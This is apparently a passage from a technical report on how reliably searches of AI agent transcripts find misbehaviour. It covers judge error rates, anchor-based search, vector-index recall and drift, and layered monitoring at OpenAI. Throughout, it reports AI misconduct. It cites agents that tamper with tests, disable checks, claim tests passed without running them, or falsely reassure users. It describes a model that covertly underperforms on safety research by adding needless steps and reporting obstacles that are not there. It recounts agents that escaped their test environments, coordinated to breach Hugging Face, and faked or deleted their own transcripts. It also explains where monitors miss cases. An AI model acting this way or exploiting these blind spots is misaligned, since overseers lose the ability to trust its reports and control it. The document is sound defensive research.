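| Random, stratified or importance sampling | Each one counts as many missed cases, so the estimate is far too high | The estimate of missed cases is too low |
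| Planted cases | No effect, because every planted transcript is a known case | Measured recall falls, by the right amount if the judge finds planted and real cases equally hard |
| Comparing searches | A false alarm from one search looks like a case that the others missed, which usually makes the estimated total too high | Cases that the judge always rejects never appear, so the estimated total is too low |

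In a sample of 3,000 transcripts with no cases, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 30. Taken at face value, these imply 100,000 missed cases. A standard correction uses the judge's known error rates:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

This works when the behaviour is at least about as common as the judge's mistakes. At the example log's prevalence, it subtracts two almost equal numbers. If the investigator thinks f is 1.00% when it is 1.01%, her estimate for the remainder is about 1,100 cases too high, when the true number is 30. She can't measure f that precisely, so people have to check every transcript the judge flags in the sample.

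Checking the flagged transcripts doesn't find the cases the judge failed to flag. If the judge recognises 90% of cases, dividing the estimate by 0.9 corrects for this on average, and the limit of 100 missed cases becomes 111. But if the 90% comes from a test in which the judge recognised 18 of 20 known cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and at 68% the limit would be about 147.

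## What searches of real model outputs have found

Published searches of real transcripts seldom include an estimate of what they missed. Most had a language model read every transcript, so no cases were missed because of an index, although the model could still overlook some. TraceDance, by contrast, has a model read only a small part of the log, and its developers tested how many cases this approach misses.

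### TraceDance

Min and colleagues, of ByteDance and the University of Illinois at Chicago, collected their 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two programs that run language models as agents. Of these, 75,076 came from Claude Code, which is mainly for software development, and 177,481 came from OpenClaw, which people use mostly for messaging, looking things up and scheduling. ByteDance's Doubao models powered most of the agents. The researchers set aside 10,000 sessions from each program to learn what kinds of bad conduct occur, which left 232,557 to search.

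A developer describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and TraceDance checks whether it already has a search program, called an anchor, for that behaviour. If it doesn't, GPT-5.6 Sol writes one and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews it. Anchors search for visible events, such as tool errors, particular arguments in a tool call, keywords, or events in a certain order. They run on ordinary processors without a language model. A cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads a condensed view of each hit and classifies whether the behaviour occurred.

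An anchor can flag the right case for the wrong reason. One anchor is meant to find agents that ignore the fix given in an error message. In a job that monitored share prices, an error message mentioned the setting "user = true", and the agent's next command used "--user". The anchor flagged the command because it didn't match "--user" to "user = true". DeepSeek confirmed the case because the message had offered three ways to solve the problem, and the agent used none of them and got the same error again.

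On average, a successful query made 128,297 session scans, including repeats, and sent 706 candidates to DeepSeek, or about one for every 180 scans. It used about 25 million tokens, including those used to write and review anchors. Reading all 232,557 sessions once would take about 11 billion tokens, judging by the average context length at the end of a session.

In a separate test, Min and colleagues chose ten behaviours that had no anchor and asked for five to ten examples of each. TraceDance found enough for nine. These are the results for five of the behaviours.

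| Behaviour | Sessions matched by the anchor | Candidates checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a test's expected result to match faulty output | 305 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Editing installed dependencies instead of the project's own code | 79 | 56 | 12 (21%) |
| Running checks on a copy of the code that lacks the edits | 1,034 | 59 | 10 (17%) |
| Overwriting a memory file without keeping its contents | 1,997 | 108 | 13 (12%) |
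| Sending several messages within a minute instead of one | 56 | 26 | 15 (58%) |

Across all nine behaviours, DeepSeek confirmed 102 of 522 candidates, or 20%. The behaviour in the first row is a form of test tampering. If its 60 candidates were typical of the 305 matching sessions, about 50 of the 65,076 coding sessions searched would show it, or one in 1,300. This estimate leaves out any cases that the anchor didn't match.

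DeepSeek's confirmations were mostly right. In the main test, two people independently reviewed each of 100 examples, and both found the behaviour in 84 of them. That test produced 4,125 examples of behaviour such as leaking passwords, skipping required checks before releasing code, and claiming that tests had passed without running them. These numbers don't show how common each behaviour is, because the search stopped at 50 examples per behaviour.

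Min and colleagues then gave nine recent models the record up to just before each bad decision. On average, 26.7% of the models' responses passed. About 38% of the failed responses, or roughly 28% of all responses, repeated the bad behaviour. Many of the other failed responses avoided it but handled the situation poorly in some other way.

### What the anchors missed

For three behaviours that already had anchors, the researchers compared TraceDance with two simpler methods, giving each method 10 million tokens. TraceDance yielded an average of 57 confirmed sessions, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 for having DeepSeek read sessions directly. The token budget didn't cover writing the anchors.

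They also used the cases found by direct reading to measure how many the anchor failed to retrieve.

| Behaviour | Sessions read | Cases found by reading | Also retrieved by the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a whole file after an editing conflict | 516 | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Reassuring the user despite unresolved problems | 120 | 67 | 42 (63%) |
| Ignoring an explicit correction | 432 | 41 | 31 (76%) |

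The second anchor targeted reassurance after a tool error, so it missed cases in which the user had reported the problem and no tool had failed. The third missed corrections that a tool returned as ordinary output, because it relied on failure markers. These cases never reach DeepSeek, so giving it a larger budget wouldn't recover them.

These samples are small, so the true shares could be as low as about 63%, 50% and 60% at 95% confidence. The comparison also covers only cases that DeepSeek detected when it read the sessions, so lies too subtle for it to detect would be missing from both counts. The method only works for common behaviour. Reading 120 sessions found 67 cases of false reassurance, but if a behaviour occurs in one session in 100,000, reading 500 sessions would almost certainly find no cases.

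A badly written anchor can miss far more. One query asked for agents that install a new software package but don't add it to the project's list of dependencies. The first anchor matched three sessions, because it required the agent to edit the list later and so excluded every agent that never did. After a review by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol removed this condition and the anchor matched 32. An investigator who saw only the first result might have concluded that the behaviour was very rare.

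Some behaviours have no suitable pattern. TraceDance rejected a request to find cases where an agent wrote a user's home directory into its code, because no anchor could reliably separate the harmful cases from the acceptable ones. Min and colleagues exclude any behaviour that someone could find only by reading every session. TraceDance might be able to find the contradictory report about unchanged tests, the example invented earlier, because an anchor can check the order of edits, test runs and claims. It would not be able to find a false statement with no related event in the log.

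### User reactions at OpenAI

People can only write an anchor for a behaviour they have thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to find failures nobody had predicted. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this, and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change. Models then group the problems by theme.

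In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and deliver it by certain times, although it could do neither. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows, without first asking whether the user wanted that. A third user objected after ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help instead of taking the obvious next step.

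Sheahan says the search covered millions of conversations but gives no exact number. A language model still has to read the conversations to detect the change in mood, but the method doesn't require a definition of each failure in advance.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models. This is a weak signal for finding every violation. If 5% of conversations show a worsening mood, they would contain only about 10% of the violations. The other 90% would be in conversations where the user seemed content or was unhappy from the start. The signal is especially likely to miss successful deception, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to be upset. Sheahan reports some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but only in conversations with a change of mood.

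The method is also a poor fit for agents that work alone. In the OpenClaw sessions that Min and colleagues studied, people wrote only 31% of the messages recorded as user input, and the software generated the rest. A search for upset users would find few reactions there. It would also need to separate people's messages from automatic reminders, since both are recorded as user input.

Sheahan checked the method in two ways. The first check compared the problems found in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the results matched known differences between the models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. This suggests that the method picks up common problems, but not that it finds rare ones. The second check used a separate test set with expert labels, on which newer judges did better than older ones. The test set contained a higher share of problem conversations than real traffic, so the same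 judges would have lower precision on a real log. Neither check measured the share of failures in the log that the search found.

### Cheating in US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its past evaluations for cheating, a behaviour it could define more precisely. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the results in *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), count a solution as cheating if it defeats the test's purpose, even if the instructions didn't forbid it.

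| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the named flaw | 4.8% |

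Hamin and Edelman call these rates, which cover only successful cheating, lower bounds. They don't give the number of transcripts, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the rates are. Even the rarest behaviour here is 100 times as common as the one in the example log, but it would still be easy to miss by hand. A random sample of 100 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of containing a behaviour with a rate of 0.1%.

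*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used three language models to review every transcript, without relying on samples or an index. The models checked each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat, with an extra category for anything else. Each model gave its findings a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the published results include only findings with an average of at least 5. If a model that reports no cheating counts as zero, a case flagged by only one model can't pass, because even a score of 10 gives an average of 3.3. This threshold reduces false alarms but probably excludes some real cases.

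The team deliberately made earlier versions of the reviewers too suspicious. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that people could remove false alarms afterwards but couldn't recover a type of cheating that the reviewers had never flagged. One version flagged every internet search, and another flagged every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People read the flagged transcripts and used them to write more precise rules.

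The reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook a legitimate way of solving a hacking challenge for a shortcut. Clearer instructions to the tested models also reduced false alarms. CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, but it considered downloading the affected program's source code acceptable. A reviewer applying the rule as written would have flagged those downloads.

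Stored transcripts also help when someone else discovers a new way to cheat. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history. The benchmark's public archive contained transcripts from many developers, so other researchers could check which results this had affected. CAISI recommends that evaluators share transcripts for this reason, or at least publish how they reviewed them.

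### Refusals and Inspect Scout

Dubois and colleagues ran the search with the best direct check of misses, though it is also among the smallest. They used Inspect Scout to look for refusals in 1,247 transcripts from four models attempting 15 hacking challenges. After their keyword search failed, they had a language model read each transcript in full, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. This model labelled each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without openly refusing, or persistent refusal.

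At first, the judge sometimes tried to solve the hacking challenge in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. The researchers fixed this by stating the judge's role more clearly and marking where the transcript began and ended.

They then compared the judge's verdicts with a researcher's labels for 400 samples. On the question of whether a transcript contained a refusal, the judge had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision P and recall R as

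F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a score of 0.998 means that recall on the labelled samples was at least 99.6%. It isn't clear which judge achieved this, because the paper names GPT-5 as the model they were validating but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.

The high score meant that the judge agreed almost perfectly with the labels, but both could still leave out a form of indirect refusal. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible or the test environment was broken. They expanded the definition to include this and ran the judge again, but they don't report a new score.

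Refusals are also easier to recognise than deception, and they were common enough for 400 samples to be a useful test. The result is good evidence that a language model can find refusals in short lists of transcripts, but we can infer little from it about how well a model would find rare deception.

UK AISI says Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, earlier work by AISI researchers Wynne and Ududec, covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models. A developer can afford to have a model read every transcript in a collection of this size, unless the transcripts are extremely long.

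### The record of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's three investigators had six days to study the conduct of about 1,200 agents, which had communicated over a shared message board. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the material, which included long transcripts, and judged that doing it by hand would have been "completely infeasible".

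GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. Corrections for ordinary judge error assume a measurable error rate, but a model protecting other agents could do well on test cases and still hide important cases in the actual search. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought that this would probably change with future models. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the search would give some protection.

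The investigators used samples for some questions. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that one agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active. To measure its influence, the investigators looked at 30 agents' transcripts and found that nine had received assignments traceable to it. If the sample was random, the share among all agents could be from about 15% to 50%. This is enough to show that the agent was influential, but not how many others worked on its projects.

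The record may also have been incomplete. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had found ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. A search cannot return a passage that an agent has deleted, and the usual estimates of recall would not count it as missing. Comparing separate records can help, because a message that appears on the shared board but not in its sender's transcript shows that the transcript is incomplete or altered.

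### Clustering and Docent

Most of these searches began with a question, but an investigator who doesn't have one yet can group the transcripts and see what they contain. Anthropic introduced an early tool for this, Clio, in 2024 to study how people use Claude without exposing private conversations. Clio has a language model describe the conversations and then clusters them by meaning.

Min and colleagues used the same approach to find out what their agents were used for. DeepSeek described the subject of each session in one short phrase and the type of task in another. An encoder turned the phrases into embeddings, k-means sorted them into 20 groups, and GPT-5.6 Sol named the groups. The method is related to LLM-driven feature discovery, but a phrase about a session's subject or task doesn't show whether the agent behaved badly. Even if it did, each group would hold hundreds of sessions,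 and a behaviour found in one session in 1,000 would be too rare to form its own group.

The researchers asked DeepSeek to list any potentially undesirable behaviour in the 20,000 sessions they had set aside. GPT-5.6 Sol combined equivalent findings, and people chose those that recurred and that an anchor could detect. Most of TraceDance's existing anchors came from this process, which would have excluded a serious act that occurred only once.

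Docent, Transluce's search tool, also used clustering in its original workflow, to group the transcripts that a judge had matched to a rubric. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main method, but doesn't say why. It now recommends having a coding agent write a step-by-step program, called an Analysis Plan.

Users can still search and cluster transcripts in an Analysis Plan. Transluce says the first step is usually a database query that selects transcripts, for example by model or test result. A language model then answers a question about each transcript, so 100 transcripts take 100 runs, and one more run can sort all the answers into groups. The program saves the result of each step, so a user who changes the last step doesn't have to rerun the earlier ones. These advantages may explain the new recommendation, but Transluce doesn't say so.

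The model reads only what the database query returns, so a badly chosen filter can miss cases, just as a TraceDance anchor can. Docent's older instructions use a search of failed runs as an example, which makes sense for finding faults in the test environment. The same filter would be a serious mistake in a search for cheating, because an agent that cheats successfully usually passes.

### Why these searches don't measure vector indexes

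The published descriptions of TraceDance, Sheahan's study, CAISI's search, the refusal search and Docent don't mention an approximate vector index. Min and colleagues used embeddings to group sessions by subject, not to retrieve bad behaviour. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a language model could use retrieval to explore a large set of transcripts, but didn't use it in their example.

| Search | Size of the log | What language models read | Check for missed cases |
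|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDance (Min and colleagues) | 232,557 sessions | 706 condensed candidates per query on average | Anchors retrieved 63% to 100% of cases found by direct reading |
| User reactions (Sheahan) | Millions of conversations | Every conversation screened | Separate test set only |
| Cheating (CAISI) | Not given | Every transcript, three times | None given, but the rates are lower bounds |
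| Refusals (Dubois and colleagues) | 1,247 transcripts | Every transcript | 400 labelled samples, F1 of 0.998 |

Most of these teams had little need for an index because their logs were small or they were willing to pay for a full reading. TraceDance's log was large, and reading all of it would cost about $22,500 per question at the $2 token price assumed earlier. But its agents left structured records of their tool calls, and searching those records for patterns was easier than searching the text by meaning.

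No published study appears to measure behaviour recall for an approximate vector index over millions of transcripts. The closest tests either measure how well an index matches exact search on web passages and images, or evaluate sparse autoencoder embeddings on collections of only 10,000 texts. The losses at each stage of the example log are therefore assumptions. TraceDance's 63% and 76% are close to the 74% of cases assumed to be among the first 10,000 results, but they come from a different search method and far more common behaviours.

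A developer could fill this gap for moderately rare behaviours at low cost. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a judge would have to read about 100,000 random transcripts to find 100 cases. At one cent per transcript, this would cost $1,000, and people would also have to check the flagged transcripts. The developer could then run the usual query against an index of the whole log and count how many of those cases it returns.

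To measure an index's recall on much rarer behaviour, a company would need a log that a model has already read in full. The coding sessions that OpenAI monitors may be such a log. If 400 of the roughly 1,000 alerts from those sessions were real cases of one behaviour, they would be enough to measure recall to within about five percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of cases that the monitor can detect.

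## What recall limits mean for monitoring

How much recall a monitor needs depends on what its operators want to conclude. A search that finds 63 of 100 cases can show that a model tampers with tests, but on its own it can't show how often this happens or that the model has stopped.

### Occurrence, frequency and complete detection

To show that a behaviour occurs at all, an investigator needs one confirmed case. If the whole search finds each of n cases with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one is

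1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With a recall of 10% and 30 cases, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. For the example log's 100 cases, a recall of 3% gives a 95% chance. An index is therefore a good way to check whether a behaviour occurs at all if there are many cases. If there is only one, the chance of finding it is just the recall, so a search is much more likely to miss a single intrusion than a widespread behaviour.

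The analyst can estimate how often the behaviour occurs without high recall, as long as she knows what the recall is. If it is 63%, then 63 confirmed cases imply a total of 100. If she knows only that it is between 40% and 80%, the total could be anywhere from 79 to 158. A random sample avoids this problem because every transcript has the same chance of selection, whatever its wording, but it has to be large enough to contain a useful number of cases. A sample of 3 million transcripts from the example log would contain about 30 cases, of which the judge would recognise 27. She could then estimate that the log holds between about 70 and 140 cases.

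Catching every instance requires almost perfect recall. With recall r, the chance of finding all n cases is rⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding all 100 takes a recall of 99.95%. Even a judge that reads the whole log has only about a one in 38,000 chance of catching all 100 if it detects 90% of cases. Checking every output is still the best option, because an index or a sample leaves most of the log unread.

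The table gives the cost of the judge and the time people spend checking for the example log, at one cent per transcript judged and five minutes per flagged transcript checked.

| Question | Recall needed | Suitable method | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it occur at all? | 3% for 100 independent cases, 95% for a single case | Index, 10,000 candidates | $100 | 13.5 hours |
| How often does it occur? | Any level, if known | Random sample of 3 million | $30,000 | 2,500 hours |
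| Can every instance be caught? | 99.95% for 100 cases | Check of every output | $100,000 | 8,300 hours |

The first row leaves out the work of building the index, which many searches share. The second row's figure is so large because the behaviour is rare. A behaviour 100 times as common would need a sample one hundredth the size. A second model could also recheck the transcripts that the judge flags before people read them, though it would reject some real cases.

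After a break-in, developers have to find every affected organisation, even though it would be cheaper to establish only that break-ins happen. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's review to establish the extent of the breaches reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, five times the price of one pass over the example log.

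### Cases that share a wording

The 96% figure assumes that each case has an independent chance of discovery. But a model that tampers with tests in one session may describe it in nearly the same words in the next, especially if the tasks are alike. The encoder then gives these passages similar embeddings, and most of them fall into the same cell. The search can find all the passages in that cell if it opens the cell, but otherwise it misses them all.

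Suppose 30 cases fall into groups with identical wording, and the search has a 10% chance of finding each group.

| Different wordings | Cases with each wording | Chance of at least one hit | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 96% | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 65% | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 41% | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 3 |

In the extreme case, where all 30 cases share one wording, the search finds all of them a tenth of the time and none otherwise, so they are no easier to find than a single case. The average number found is three in every row, so measuring average recall would not reveal the difference between rows.

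Recall limits matter most when a search finds nothing. If recall is 63% and the search misses cases independently, it has only a 5% chance of missing all of three cases, so an empty result would be good evidence that the log contains very few. But if all the cases share a wording, the chance of missing them all is 37% whether there are three or 3,000.

Random sampling avoids this weakness because each transcript is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its wording. A random sample of one million transcripts, a tenth of the log, has a 96% chance of including at least one of 30 cases, even if all 30 are identical. Judging the sample costs $10,000, 100 times as much as the indexed search. An investigator with less money can repeat the search with different queries, add a word search or use a second encoder. If three searches each have an independent 10% chance of finding the shared wording,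 there is a 27% chance that at least one will find it. Small changes to one query help less, because the new query will probably search many of the same cells in the index.

Monitors that read transcripts directly can also miss groups of similar cases. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on the model. In sessions on safety research, the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

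Researchers noticed the pattern themselves and then tested it with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. The comparison is evidence that the behaviour occurs, but it doesn't identify any one session as a case or establish a motive. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly.

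### A new model in an old vocabulary

Recall can also change after an investigator has measured it. A vocabulary tree divides the space into cells based on the passages it was trained on. A new model may use different phrases, call different tools or write longer reports, so its passages may concentrate in a few existing cells or lie near the boundaries between them.

In *DeDrift*, Baranchuk, Douze and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of change on 86 million embeddings of video advertisements spanning two years and 84 million embeddings of Flickr photographs spanning seven years. They kept three months of content in the index, replaced the oldest month with a new one at each step, and searched it with items from the following month. They compared a version of the index whose cells were trained on its current content with one that kept the cells learned from the first three months. The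 table shows index recall for the ten nearest videos, with 16,384 cells, in the month when the two versions differed most.

| Distances computed per query | Cells trained on current content | Cells trained on the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.842 | 0.732 |
| 12,000 | 0.914 | 0.845 |
| 30,000 | 0.966 | 0.938 |
| 60,000 | 0.985 | 0.973 |

Opening more cells recovers most of the loss but makes the search slower. The pattern was the same for the photographs, but the losses were smaller. Cells built by two-level residual quantisation did somewhat worse in one setting, where recall for videos fell from 0.651 to 0.531.

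Changes in content affected compressed codes much less than they affected cells. With product quantisation at 32 bytes per vector and an exhaustive search, recall for videos was 0.441 whether the centres came from old or current content. Baranchuk and colleagues think this is because the short lists of centres fit the data so loosely to begin with that the fit gets little worse when the data changes. If recall falls after the content of a log changes, the cells are therefore a more likely cause than the codes.

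The size of the effect for transcripts is hard to predict. Transcripts can change more abruptly than photographs or advertisements, because a developer can replace a model overnight. But a new model that does the same work in the same language may produce embeddings much like the old one's. The earlier test with photographs of Oxford and Paris shows that a badly matched vocabulary can do far more damage, though the two cities probably differ more than two versions of a coding agent do.

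Leaf weights also go out of date. In the example log, a leaf that 50 transcripts reach has a weight of 12.2. Suppose the log doubles to 20 million transcripts, and 100,000 of them reach that leaf because they contain a phrase that a new model uses often. The leaf's weight should fall to 5.3, and if the index keeps the old value, routine text will rank far too high. Updating the weights requires new counts but doesn't require rebuilding the tree.

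Drift can also make comparisons between models misleading. If a search finds 63 cases from the old model and 32 from the new one in logs of equal size, the behaviour may have become half as common, or recall may have fallen by half. The users and tasks may have changed too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a way to keep these constant by having different models continue the same set of real conversations, with the users' identities removed. For agent tasks, another language model simulates the results of tool calls. Inconsistencies in these simulations can reveal the test to the model being tested and change its behaviour.

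### Saved queries for new transcripts

A search can only return passages that are already in the index. If an indexing program runs once a night, a new transcript may not be searchable for up to 24 hours, which is too long when a break-in is under way.

New transcripts can go into a small separate store until the program adds them to the main index. If 100,000 transcripts arrive each day, the embeddings of their 500,000 passages take up about 2 GB, and the program can compare a query with all of them in well under a second. This search doesn't divide the passages into cells, so it doesn't miss any near cell boundaries.

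An investigator can also save her queries and run them automatically on new transcripts. The system compares each new passage with a short list of saved queries, which may include embeddings of confirmed cases. Future transcripts can't be ranked in full, so each query needs a minimum similarity instead of a fixed number of results. She can set this threshold from the existing log. If the 10,000th result for one query had a similarity of 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 would pass about 100 new transcripts a day, as long as new traffic resembles the old.

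With 20 saved queries, the judge reads at most about 2,000 transcripts a day, which costs $20, compared with $1,000 for reading all 100,000. With the same query, encoder and judge as before, each saved query would find about 67% of cases of its behaviour, compared with 63% through the index. Saved queries would still miss the other third, as well as any behaviour nobody had saved a query for.

### Signs of drift and when to rebuild

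The most direct test for drift is to repeat the comparison with exact search, using recent passages and queries. If index recall was 0.95 at launch and is 0.85 on this month's transcripts, the cells no longer fit the new data. An average over the whole log can hide the drop, because the old passages may still be easy to find.

Two other signs are cheap enough to check every day. One is the average distance from new passages to their nearest centres. If it rises well above the average for the passages that trained the tree, the new text lies in regions that the tree covers poorly. The other is how unevenly passages fill the cells. Baranchuk and colleagues note that unfamiliar content leads to cells of very unequal size, which slows the search. The usual measure is the imbalance factor,

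K · Σ pᵢ²,

where K is the number of cells and pᵢ is the share of all passages in cell i. It equals 1 when all cells have the same size. With four cells that hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the passages, it is 2.08. If queries are distributed like the passages, a search that opens one cell then has to check about twice as many passages on average as it would with equal cells.

It also helps to record each saved query's hit rate separately for each model version. If a query returned 100 transcripts a day before a new release and only 10 after it, an investigator can read a random sample of transcripts, or plant test cases written in the new model's style, to check whether the model's behaviour has changed or only its wording.

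According to Baranchuk and colleagues, engineers usually monitor an index's performance and rebuild the index when performance drops noticeably. Rebuilding an index of billions of vectors takes a lot of computation and disrupts the services that use it. Their method adjusts the cells to new content without reassigning every stored vector. They report that it removes almost all of the loss in accuracy and is up to 100 times faster than a full rebuild.

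The example log is small enough for a simpler policy: the investigator can rebuild the tree after every major model release and whenever recall on recent transcripts falls below her target. Once one server has clustered the training sample, it can file all the log's passages in a new tree within minutes. Until the new tree is ready, she can open more cells in the old one. The training sample should include passages from both old and new models so that the older part of the log stays searchable.

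A new index tree won't help if exact search also ranks the new model's known cases too low. The search then needs a different query or encoder. Changing the encoder is much more work than changing the tree, because embeddings from two encoders can't be compared. The new encoder has to process all 50 billion tokens, and every saved query needs a new embedding and threshold.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

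A developer can combine a low-compute screen, a random sample and full checks in one system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit, the first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms.

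When the probes flag something, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer also finds something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the wider record to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, another layer compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before the system alerts a person. Internal coding sessions and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

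OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. The sample can help answer this because it doesn't depend on what the probes are designed to detect.

Suppose such a system screened the example log and the probes flagged 60 of the 100 cases. A 5% sample of the rest would contain about two of the other 40, so the reviewer would see 62 cases instead of 60. The sample hardly raises recall, but it helps measure what the probes miss, because each case found in it represents about 20 among the unflagged outputs. The estimate is rough, since finding two cases is consistent with about 5 to 140 missed ones. If the sample contained none and the reviewer recognised everything it read, the probes would have missed at most about 60, with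 95% confidence. Reading the sample would cost about $5,000.

A small sample can't be relied on to reveal a few serious incidents. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and that this traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents involved six runs. If runs were sampled independently, the sample had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six. There would have to be about 1,500 such runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of this size is still useful for estimating how often a model does something common.

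OpenAI tested its system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. During a real training run in September, the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Searching an index that updates once a night could not have produced an alert that quickly.

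These two successes don't establish the system's recall. The replay used an incident OpenAI already knew about, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of it. OpenAI's post doesn't give detection rates. The original incident began in evaluations with no misalignment monitors running, and a monitor's recall is zero for traffic it doesn't cover. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal coding sessions. But false alarms still prevent it from running round-the-clock alerts for every kind of work.

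Even a monitor that checks every transcript can miss behaviour that no single transcript reveals. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination visible only across a group of agents. To detect these, a monitor has to combine records from many sessions, for example by counting how often agents try another route after a system denies them access. A model may also word its output so that a search misses it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that the company could soon have much less confidence in its current monitors if future models become harder to monitor at the same rate.

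Some dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the log. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents to change tasks and environments to provoke misconduct. It reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These tests can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often it occurs in normal use. OpenAI also warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

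If a single missed instance of a behaviour could do serious harm, a developer can't rely on finding it afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, and safeguards that block actions. A working sandbox can stop a break-in even if every monitor misses the attempt.
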